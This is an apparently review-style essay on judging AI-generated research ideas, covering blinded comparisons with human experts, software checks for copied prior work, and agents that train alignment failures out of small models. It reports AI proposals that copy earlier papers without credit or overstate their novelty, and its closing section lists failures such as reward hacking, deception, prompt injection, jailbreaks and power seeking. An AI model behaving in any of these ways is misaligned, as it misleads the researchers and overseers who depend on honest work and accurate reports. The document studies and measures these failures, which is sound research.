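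Careless work on the AI projects doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers rated the AI and expert projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original proposal and for code quality, and the researchers made about three changes per project in both groups.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers had given the proposals the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished work could see whether they did. In the experiments, "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen measurements and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had hardly mentioned.

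The AI also proposed more work than could be done in three months. Six of its proposals called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. No human proposal needed that change. One of the six had included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which was much of what the first reviewers had liked about it. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues left these six out, so overambitious plans account for only a small part of the fall.

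The drop in novelty scores is perhaps the most useful result here. It is also the oddest, because carrying out an idea can't make it less novel. If the average falls by a full point, either the second panel scored the novelty of the findings as well as the idea, or the first panel partly scored how new the proposal sounded. Both explanations weaken the case for using a proposal's novelty score as evidence of a conceptual contribution.

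### Studies with newer models

The 2026 studies change the task, the human entries or both, so they don't directly show how much AI ideas have improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues) compared one-page research plans for eight projects. For each project, an expert wrote one plan and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote one each, in a single attempt with no selection afterwards. Four human reviewers gave the experts' plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Human experts had conceived all eight projects, so the study tested planning rather than coming up with ideas.

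In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 proposals from student teams, some of which used AI. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two groups, and revision helped both. Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the proposals were much less closely matched than in the 2024 study.

Newer agents did worse against published research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source scored agents' proposals below papers from 2026 on most measures. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the work of about 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories was rigorous but less novel than human work. The novelty lead of 2024 has not reappeared in these results, but a published paper is a much harder standard than a proposal written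 in 5.5 hours.

Lack of variety is less of a problem in newer models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of scientists that Evans described, which covered hypotheses from 26 models. Models without a reasoning stage tended to converge on similar hypotheses, whereas those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' own. A narrower weakness remains in predicting that an expected effect is absent. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had done so, none of the models did.

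AI judges have also changed. In 2024 the best of them agreed with the human ranking 53.3 per cent of the time. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra. The model is therefore about as good a stand-in for an expert as another expert when all the ideas are AI-written, but these results don't show whether it would judge human-written ideas fairly.

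There is good reason to doubt that it would. In the physics study, both of the main AI judges scored AI-written plans about a point higher than human ones, but the human panel did not share that preference. The judge in *Beyond Better Ideas* also favoured AI-assisted work, and the AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. AI judges' verdicts can also be unstable. Sternlicht and colleagues found that telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without saying which, could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

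### How to blind a comparison of framings

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether an agent can frame the reef problem as well as people can. As with sealed questions in biology, someone with no favoured answer writes the brief ("Why do reefs beside seagrass recover faster?"), and the agent and the people all receive the same papers and data. The brief should not mention water quality or disease, because the test is about choosing between them.

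The choice of human writers can decide the result. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* included a small human baseline, in which seven doctoral students with ten minutes per idea and no internet wrote 148 ideas, which were compared with 160 from GPT-5.2. The researchers call this a sanity check, and it would be unwise to treat it as more, because scientists rarely work that way. The writers' effort also matters. In the physics study, the AI's advantage was largest where the human plan was thin, with a correlation of −0.95 between the human score and the gap. Part of that correlation arises because the gap is calculated from the human score, but the weakest human plan scored only 2.4 out of 5 and probably made the AI look better than it was. For the reefs, the writers should be people who work on reef recovery and have enough time and pay to take the task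 seriously. They should offer framings they have never presented in public, because a judge may recognise ones they have.

Both sides should also have a similar opportunity to choose their best ideas. If the agent may generate 200 framings and submit one, it should be compared with a person who may do the same over several weeks, or with a group of people who choose their best. A simpler rule is that each writer and each run of the agent submits five framings and marks a favourite. Judges score all five. The average score measures the quality of a typical idea, and the favourites' scores show whether the writer or the agent can tell which of its own ideas is good. The organisers should report every run, including abandoned ones.

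Framings are harder to reword than methods, because a framing may consist largely of a new term or a new way of dividing up the problem. A language model told to smooth the style could turn "borrowed immunity" into "pathogen reduction". An editor who doesn't know the source of each entry can instead rewrite it to fit a short form that states what the framing claims, which view it replaces, what it predicts and what would count against it. The human writers should then confirm that their idea has survived, and a second editor should compare the agent's entries with the originals. In the 2024 study, the first author did this checking, chose the third group's proposals and, as the study states, expected the AI to win. It would be better to give these jobs to people with no stake in the outcome.

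Even when the source of a plan is hidden, judges try to guess it, and they are often right. In the physics study, they correctly identified 79 per cent of AI plans and 72 per cent of human ones, even though all the plans shared a template and ChatGPT had corrected the experts' grammar. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had five tidy steps, gave round-number timelines or cited nothing. Author–year citations, the word "we" and jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" suggested a person. Two judges sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. The strongest AI judges used similar clues and got all 32 plans right. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers labelled the agents' proposals as AI-written more often than the papers, by over 45 percentage points. They may have marked the proposals down partly because they recognised them as AI-written.

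Organisers can remove some of these clues by asking everyone for citations in the same format, setting a narrow word limit and banning timelines. They should also ask each judge to guess the source after scoring, because a trial with other people, like the one in 2024, doesn't show what the actual judges believed. If the agent leads only among judges who guessed wrong, or only among those who guessed right, beliefs about the source have probably affected the scores. This check is imperfect, since a judge may guess "AI" because an entry seemed poor.

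Each framing also needs several judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), ten raters each reviewed four AI ideas, one from each of four methods, so each of the 40 ideas received only one review. When reviewers agree as little as they did in 2024, one review is very weak evidence about an idea. Judges should score interest, plausibility and apparent newness separately, and name any earlier work they know. The statistics should treat the writer or the run as the unit of analysis, because five framings from one ecologist are not independent.

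### When the judges already know the source

No mathematician can now judge the unit distance disproof without knowing that an AI produced it. Blinding is also impossible when only a few people understand a subject and they know one another's work. Judges who know that an AI produced an idea may be biased for or against it. Bao and colleagues found that more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated these hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

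One substitute is to measure the effect of the label. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated AI answers to medical questions, first knowing which model had written each one and then without knowing. The second round used different questions, so a change in scores could come from the questions or the blinding. A better test would give the same unfamiliar framing to two random groups of judges and tell only one group that an AI wrote it. This can't be done for a famous proof, but it would show how much the label affects the judgments of a field's experts, and readers could discount those experts' opinions of the proof accordingly.

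Another substitute gives up blinding to get better-informed judges. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so that the agent could not look up the answers, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work, knowing where the difficulties lay after months on the same question. They scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

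The reviews are more informative than the scores. Both sets of authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets, abandoned them too soon and settled for weaker claims. If that is typical, these agents were closer to researchers in proposing ideas than in judging which ones deserved a proper test. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

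The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a favourite answer, so they may have marked down a good approach for differing from their own. But the agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues also note that developers who rely on blind peer review can choose not to disclose their rejected papers. They released their reviews, and other experts can check the verdicts against the agent's work where the original paper is already public. In future tests, the organisers could send the human paper and the agent's paper together to outside reviewers, without names, before either becomes public.

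## Searching for prior work with experts and with software

In most blinded comparisons, judges score an idea's novelty from what they already know. A search for prior art instead tries to find a specific earlier paper. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 experts search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, and confirmed that 24 per cent of the documents copied earlier papers or borrowed heavily from them without credit. Several groups have since built software for such searches, partly because people can't check everything an agent proposes. The software can miss the source of an old idea and pass it as new, or wrongly flag a new idea as old.

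### Experts who expected to find copying

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the agent from Si and colleagues' 2024 study, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These proposals covered the experts' own specialties in natural-language processing, and each expert chose three from a set of five. The other 14 were four proposals from the 2024 study and ten papers by the AI Scientist, which developers had already made public as examples. The experts counted only papers available by April 2024, when the model's training data ended. They scored each document on a five-point scale.

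| Score | What the expert found | Documents | Scores settled with source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes parts of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

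Whenever an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier paper's authors and adjusted the score to fit their answer. Twelve scores stayed at 4 or 5, which gives the 24 per cent. In another six cases the authors could not be reached, and including these raises the figure to 36 per cent. According to the published abstract, a further 32 per cent of the documents partly overlapped with earlier work. Only two documents seemed completely original.

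The last column also gives a rough idea of how often the experts overreached. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to source authors only about scores of 4 or 5, so the six settled scores of 3 or 2 must have been lowered because of the authors' answers. That is a third of the 18 cases in which authors replied. Source authors gain credit if they agree that someone copied them, but evidently they didn't always agree.

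Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 public examples. These five included two of the four proposals from the 2024 study, in which experts had rated the AI's proposals as more novel than people's. Four proposals are far too small a sample to overturn that result, but these two cases show that a proposal can impress specialists and still closely follow a published paper.

The confirmed rate was 36 per cent for the public examples and 19 per cent for the new proposals. In a reply to the conference's reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi said that the first author had assessed ten of the examples during early exploratory work and counted as one of the 13 experts. Someone who already suspects copying may search harder or judge more harshly, but with so few documents, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

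### How the instruction changes the answer

When an expert looks for copying and names an earlier paper, anyone can compare that paper with the proposal. Nobody else can check a novelty score of 6 out of 10, because it records only the reviewer's impression. Gupta and Pruthi compare their instruction to look for copying to asking programmers to look for bugs, because people who expect bugs find more of them and others can then confirm that each one is real.

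Finding no prior work is weaker evidence than finding a match, because the idea may be new or the expert may have run out of time. The experts already often spent more than an hour on a single document. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard their figure as probably a lower bound. But the instruction can also lead an expert to mistake a loose resemblance for a match, so the figure may be too low or too high. Emails to source authors corrected some of the overstated matches scored 4 or 5, but the scores of 3 that make up the 32 per cent had no similar check.

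The scores also don't show how an overlap arose. The agent's prompt prohibited copying the retrieved papers, but a document that scored 5 may be a rediscovery or idea plagiarism from the training data.

The study's largest gap is its lack of a control group. The experts read no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have scored 4 or 5 if the experts had searched for sources with equal suspicion. When a reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find complaints of copying in old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences. The rate ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 per cent across the conferences. This is a poor substitute for a control group because the old reviewers weren't told to hunt for sources, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss copying without that instruction. The low rates may mainly reflect how little the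 reviewers looked for copying.

A proper control would mix human and AI proposals, hide which were which, and ask the experts to look for copying in all of them. Including a few deliberate copies would show how often the experts find a source when one exists. The samples would also need to be larger. With 50 documents, chance alone could produce an observed rate of 24 per cent when the true rate is anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. If the same search found copying in 15 per cent of human proposals, most of the rate found for AI could reflect how common copying is in research proposals generally.

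The conference's area chair recommended a less prominent place for the paper because of its small sample and probable bias, but it later won an Outstanding Paper award. The award seems reasonable for a study that changed the question, as long as readers don't take 24 per cent as a general rate, since 40 of the 50 documents came from a single agent.

### High novelty scores from multi-step systems

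Newer systems might copy less because they work through more steps before settling on an idea. To explore this, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five designs. One drafts a plan and criticises it. Three follow the AI Scientist's second version, Google's co-scientist, and OpenAI's Deep Research, which divides a question into smaller ones. The fifth loads many abstracts into Gemini 3 Pro and looks for gaps. Six experts each rated five proposals from 0 to 5 without knowing which design had produced them.

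The co-scientist and Gemini designs averaged 4.17 for novelty, Deep Research 3.83, the AI Scientist design 3.50 and self-criticism 2.17. (The abstract gives 2.33 for self-criticism, which is its average across novelty, feasibility and impact.) A two-point gap is large, so the self-criticism proposals probably did seem less original to these experts. Comparisons between subjects are much weaker because most subjects had only one expert.

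Saraogi and colleagues conclude that multi-step designs can reduce plagiarism, but they acknowledge that they ran no plagiarism check. Their data can't support the conclusion, because the proposals from 2024 also earned good novelty scores from experts, and a search then found sources for two of the four public examples. A multi-step system might even make a borrowed idea harder to recognize, since each revision moves the wording further from the source. The same experts could settle the question by searching for sources for the ten or so proposals they rated highest.

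### Why software misses the source

Every document that scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study had passed an automated novelty check. In the agent they used, a language model writes queries for the Semantic Scholar database, collects up to 100 papers, picks the ten most relevant, and compares the proposal with each. This check discards only about 1 per cent of proposals.

To test such tools on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals and disguise the copying. They tried the Semantic Scholar method on these copies. On a sample of 36, they also tried OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, and Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service. They judged all three inadequate, even though a deliberate copy of one paper should be easier to trace than a proposal that blends several. The main difficulty was finding the source paper.

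A keyword search easily misses a paper that expresses the same idea in different terms, as Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. Their checker also searches for passages that resemble the idea as a whole, then uses a language model to rank the results by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. In their tests, its judgments matched those of experts about 13 per cent more than existing approaches did.

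But those judgments depend on a lenient definition of novelty. Shahid and colleagues call an idea novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. By this rule, a well-known explanation of reef recovery would count as novel if someone proposed to test it in a new way. The experts, who were two of the paper's own authors, also had trouble agreeing. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.68 when they considered only the supplied papers. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper, so novelty judgments can go wrong even when the search finds the right paper.

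Some details of earlier work appear only in the full text. *NoveltyAgent* (Hou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a finished paper into separate points of novelty and compares each with the full text of about 200 earlier papers. In one case it found that an earlier method used a particular gating mechanism that the earlier paper's abstract did not mention. The system also checks each statement in its final report against the work cited for it.

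NoveltyAgent's reports cited about nine different papers on average, compared with three for OpenAI's GPT-5 DeepResearch. They also scored 9.33 out of 10 on a checklist of 69 questions, against 8.47 for DeepResearch. But NoveltyAgent scored only 63.6 per cent, and DeepResearch 29.2 per cent, on the questions about whether a report described the cited works faithfully. Users who rely on either system's account of an earlier paper without opening it take a considerable risk. The checklist measures the quality of the report, and a thorough report can still reach the wrong verdict on novelty.

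A more basic problem is that NoveltyAgent looks for prior work among the works that the paper cites and the works that those cite. A person or model that copied an idea from an earlier work without credit, or had never heard of that work, will not have cited it. The second layer of citations may recover a well-known source, but probably not the obscure Lisbon thesis on meadow shelter. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may omit niche work.

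### How ClaimNov checks a proposal

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (October 2026) introduces ClaimNov, a check that also works on parts of a proposal. The paper argues that most good papers combine new contributions with established ones, so a single verdict on the whole gives a researcher too little information.

ClaimNov first uses a small language model to extract the proposal's claims, usually two or three. Each claim gets a type: problem (a new question, task or framing), method, result, or resource (such as a dataset). ClaimNov has already done the same for the abstracts in a pool of earlier papers. For each claim in the proposal, it then retrieves the most similar earlier claims of the same type, at most one per paper.

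Next, the model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A rating of 1 means the claims are unrelated, 3 means partial coverage with important differences, and 5 means full coverage. ClaimNov converts a rating r into a number between 0 and 1,

e = (r − 1) / 4,

and sorts these numbers from highest to lowest. The coverage of the claim is an average in which each match counts half as much as the one before it:

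a = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

To obtain a novelty score N for the whole proposal, ClaimNov averages the coverage of the claims and subtracts the result from 1:

N = 1 − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

The weight w is 0.4 for a problem claim, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource. These weights reflect a judgment about what matters in AI research, and other fields would need their own.

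Suppose an agent proposes to treat reef disease as a problem of water quality, and to follow the bacteria with a technique from hospitals. The framing is a problem claim. If its three closest matches have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, they become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the coverage is

(1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.75 = 0.714.

The technique is a method claim. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 become 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which gives a coverage of 0.375 / 1.75 = 0.214. The proposal's novelty is then

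N = 1 − (0.4 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 0.214) / 0.6 = 0.45.

In the last step, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their matches and the abstracts of the matching papers. It decides whether any single paper already addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. If so, ClaimNov rejects the proposal and names the paper. In the reef example, the verdict would depend on whether the model treated the framing or the technique as the proposal's core.

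This last step is necessary because the score is a poor guide on its own. A single earlier paper is enough to show that a claim is not new, but the formula averages an exact match with weaker ones, which lowers the score. If one paper covers a claim completely and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.50. In a test on claims that reviewers had called either novel or already established, the ratings ranked a novel claim above an established one about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

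### The audit of seven existing checks

The ClaimNov researchers built four sets of proposals to measure both kinds of error.

| Set | Size | How the researchers made it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised copies | 400 | Four rewritings each of 100 papers from the ICML 2026 conference | Reject if the source is in the pool |
| Ideas realised later | 400 | AI ideas that add to 2025 papers, with at least one contribution that people later published | Pass |
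| Disputed papers | 160 | Conference submissions in which a reviewer traced one contribution to a named earlier paper | Name the earlier paper without rejecting for that alone |
| Hybrids | 100 | Ideas realised later, with one known contribution added | Pass and name the earlier paper |

The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest used a different theoretical starting point, removed every name and number, and changed the order and emphasis. The original ICML papers came out after March 2026, too late for the judge to have seen them in training. The researchers dropped 20 copies whose pools contained only the source, leaving 380.

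The researchers tested seven existing checks. Four already worked as filters: those from the AI Scientist's first version, CoI-Agent, Si and colleagues' agent, and AutoResearchClaw. The researchers had to add or choose a pass mark for the other three, from ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the AI Scientist's second version. AutoResearchClaw's check only compares words, and the other six used Sonnet 4.6 as their judge.

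| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Copies still rejected after removal of the source | False alarms on ideas realised later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Si and colleagues' agent | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
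| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The middle column shows the results after the researchers removed the source from the pool. Nothing left in the pool contained the idea, so a check that had really recognised the source should have let the proposal pass. Si and colleagues' check still rejected 359 of the 380 proposals, so its perfect catch rate is almost no evidence that it can recognise copying.

That result is surprising because the check discarded only about 1 per cent of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The audit replaced the check's judge with a newer model and its keyword search with a pool of papers chosen for their similarity to the idea. The check compares the idea with five papers one at a time and rejects it if any of them seems to match. Even if each comparison had only a 10 per cent chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, the check would reject 41 per cent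 of new ideas (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Scientist's first check changed in the same way, from classifying all twelve of Beel and colleagues' ideas as novel to rejecting over half of the supposedly new ideas in the audit. A check's error rate depends on its instructions, model and papers, so developers need to measure it again whenever they change one of them.

ClaimNov caught 97 per cent of the copies and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the ideas realised later. CoI-Agent came close, and the difference is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for many test items coming from the same papers. ClaimNov's advantage is clearer on the hybrids, where it passed 91 and CoI-Agent passed 76. When the researchers changed ClaimNov to reject a proposal if an earlier paper seemed to establish any central claim, it caught every copy but wrongly flagged 56.8 per cent of the ideas realised later.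 Such a rule would reject most ordinary science, which builds on known results.

ClaimNov is worse at identifying the earlier work behind a single contribution. It ranked the right paper first for 25 of the hybrids, while a standard keyword search ranked it first for 74. For the disputed papers, it ranked the reviewer's choice first 21 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a simple measure of similarity between whole texts. However, human annotators judged only 59 of a sample of 100 disputes to be genuine challenges to a paper's novelty.

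### Deliberate copies and ordinary repeats

The 97 per cent figure is for deliberate copies, which keep every contribution of the original. An agent that unknowingly repeats an old idea usually changes some of the details, and ClaimNov does much worse on these repeats. The researchers had a language model search 3,000 generated ideas for any that an earlier paper had carried out. ClaimNov rejected only 18 per cent of the 407 such ideas they tested it on. The same judge rejected 55 per cent when it read the nearest abstracts instead of the list of claims.

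The language model's matches were not always right, so people checked a small sample. They agreed that 9 of 15 matched ideas had already been done, and a version of ClaimNov had rejected one of the nine. They also read 45 of the ideas realised later, including some that the researchers had picked because their status was doubtful. They confirmed 28 as new relative to the pool and judged that the other 17 had already been done, none of which ClaimNov had rejected. Only one annotator judged each idea, comparing it with 20 abstracts, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that ClaimNov rarely rejects new ideas partly because it rarely rejects any idea that an AI has not deliberately copied.

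In the invented set of 100 ideas, of which 20 are new, a catch rate of 97 per cent with false alarms of 1.5 per cent would mean that about 88 per cent of the ideas that pass are new. With a catch rate of 18 per cent, that share falls to 23 per cent, slightly below the 26 per cent in the earlier example based on a reviewer's surprise. An agent's ordinary output is probably closer to the second case.

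Small pools also made the test easier. Each copy's source was among at most 20 papers, whereas Shahid and colleagues point out that a real search involves hundreds of millions of possible matches. When the researchers enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 heavily disguised copies, down from 35.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, checked the heavier ones and then judged them, and a model may find its own rewording easier to see through than a person's. Two judges from other companies caught 83 and 88 per cent of the copies in a slightly smaller set, compared with 96 per cent for Sonnet. They are also weaker models, so the difference could come from ability, familiarity or both. Disguises written by people would help separate the two.

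The extraction step may be ClaimNov's most serious weakness for judging conceptual contributions. Reviewers challenged the novelty of a problem or framing in 37 of the disputes, but ClaimNov extracted a problem claim from only 19 of those papers. It extracted a method claim in all 42 disputes about methods. ClaimNov therefore often misses framings, even though it gives them more weight than any other type of claim. It also uses only the abstracts of earlier papers, and the researchers tested it only on AI research in English.

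ClaimNov also has no access to unpublished work, such as Mestre's private drafts. A clean result means the idea is absent from the papers in the pool, so anyone who reports one should also report what the pool contained and the latest date it covered.

### The novelty asserted and the novelty allowed

Finding an earlier paper doesn't settle what a proposal can still claim. Researchers often have good reasons to use an old method, such as replicating a result or comparing settings, and this is acceptable as long as they don't present the method as their own. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how much novelty a text claims and how much it can claim given the prior work.

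A language model scores each claim twice, from 0 to 4. For the asserted score, ℓ, it reads only the claim and judges how strongly the wording suggests something new. The scale runs from no novelty, through a substantive advance, to being first or superior. For the supportable score, ℓ*, it also reads an excerpt from the earlier paper and judges how much of that novelty the evidence permits. The proposal's "Gap" is the total excess over all its claims:

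Gap = Σ max(ℓ − ℓ*, 0).

Suppose three claims assert levels 4, 2 and 1, while the evidence supports levels 1, 2 and 3. The excesses are 3, 0 and 0, so the Gap is 3. The third claim is below the level its evidence supports, but this does not reduce the Gap.

Du and colleagues tested whether showing a model the decisive earlier paper would be enough to correct its claims. In matched pairs of proposals, they gave the model either that paper or another on the same topic without the main idea. Across three rounds, the decisive paper made no clear difference to the average Gap.

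Human annotators then read 175 of the proposals that models had written when the decisive paper was available to them. The models acknowledged the paper's relevance in 137 proposals but correctly credited it with the idea in only 61. In 71, they presented a narrower feature as their new contribution, and in 37 of those the paper already contained that feature. A citation, or a log showing that an agent opened the source, is therefore weak evidence that the agent has given proper credit.

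The Gap is an imprecise measure. It fell in some proposals that still claimed the main idea and did not fall in others that had withdrawn the claim. The two measures of improvement agreed in 91 of the 175 cases, about half. Distinguishing asserted from supportable novelty is useful, but the total can hide the one claim a reader cares about.

RINI (Research Idea Novelty Inspection) examines each claim separately. It links each statement about the main idea to an exact passage in the earlier paper, checks any narrower claim against the same paper, and makes at most four small edits. One proposal introduced a "Token-Level Max-Sum" method for finding relevant passages, but a published system called ColBERT already worked that way. RINI's edits added credit to ColBERT and turned the proposal's claims of better performance into questions for the experiment to test, leaving the method and the experiment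 unchanged.

Du and colleagues compared three ways of revising 240 proposals with faulty claims. Annotators, who did not know which method had produced each revision, judged that RINI had repaired 72.2 per cent. A model that received the same earlier paper and simply rewrote the proposal repaired 39.1 per cent, and a model that revised without the paper repaired 11.7 per cent. Each revision had only one annotator, but the differences are large. RINI and the simple rewrite both had a considerable advantage over an agent working alone, because Du and colleagues supplied the decisive paper and told the model which idea the paper already contained.

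## AI safety research by agents and the judging of proposals

A search for earlier work can show that an idea is old, but not whether a new idea is worth pursuing. Two studies from August 2026, both with authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, are relevant to that judgment in AI safety. In one, agents outscored experienced researchers at correcting faults that benchmarks can measure. In the other, most models did about as well as chance at predicting which research proposals safety researchers would prefer.

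### Ten faults and a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves badly by its developers' standards. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time. The agents had to train the failure out of a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) without making it less capable.

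| Failure | What the model does | Model trained | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
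| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
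| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The last column combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the share of the gap closed is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The overall figure is the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63. If one benchmark does not improve at all, the overall figure is zero.

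Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and waited for a monitor to approve the code. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program returned the scores, which the agents shared on a forum. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. In the main runs they tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

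The best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### One human attempt against 150

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI to help search for papers and write, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented it, trained the model three times and scored the results the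 same way they scored the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10 per cent of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67 per cent. For deception, the best human idea closed at least half of the gap. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, gives 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for people. Those figures make the difference look larger than it should, because they apparently compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

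The researchers submitted each idea once and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and is partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A single difficult benchmark is enough to produce a zero, and an agent that scored zero could try again within the hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and do not call this a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

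Thirty runs that began with a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas increased the variety of methods at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents then settled into one family of techniques, as they did without guidance.

### Whether the winning methods were new

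Most of the agents' methods were adapted from known ones. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4 per cent with it, but this was only one run.

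The winning method for deception, which the agent gave the grand name "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", is a sensible refinement of an existing technique. Like the best human idea, it trained the model to give its own honest answer under pressure, and both proposals cited earlier work on this technique. The agent's main addition was pairs of examples that were identical except that a planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The model therefore had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything it was told.

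Three Claude models with web search rated the ideas from 1 to 100 for distance from earlier work and for surprise. Human ideas averaged 45 for distance and 42 for surprise, the agents' winning methods 42 and 36, and their typical methods 37 and 33. On the surprise scale, scores from 21 to 40 mean an obvious combination of standard techniques, and scores from 41 to 60 mean a non-obvious adaptation. The difference between the human ideas and the winners is small, and there were only seven winners. But AI judges have tended to favour AI-written ideas in other studies, so bias is unlikely to explain the human lead.

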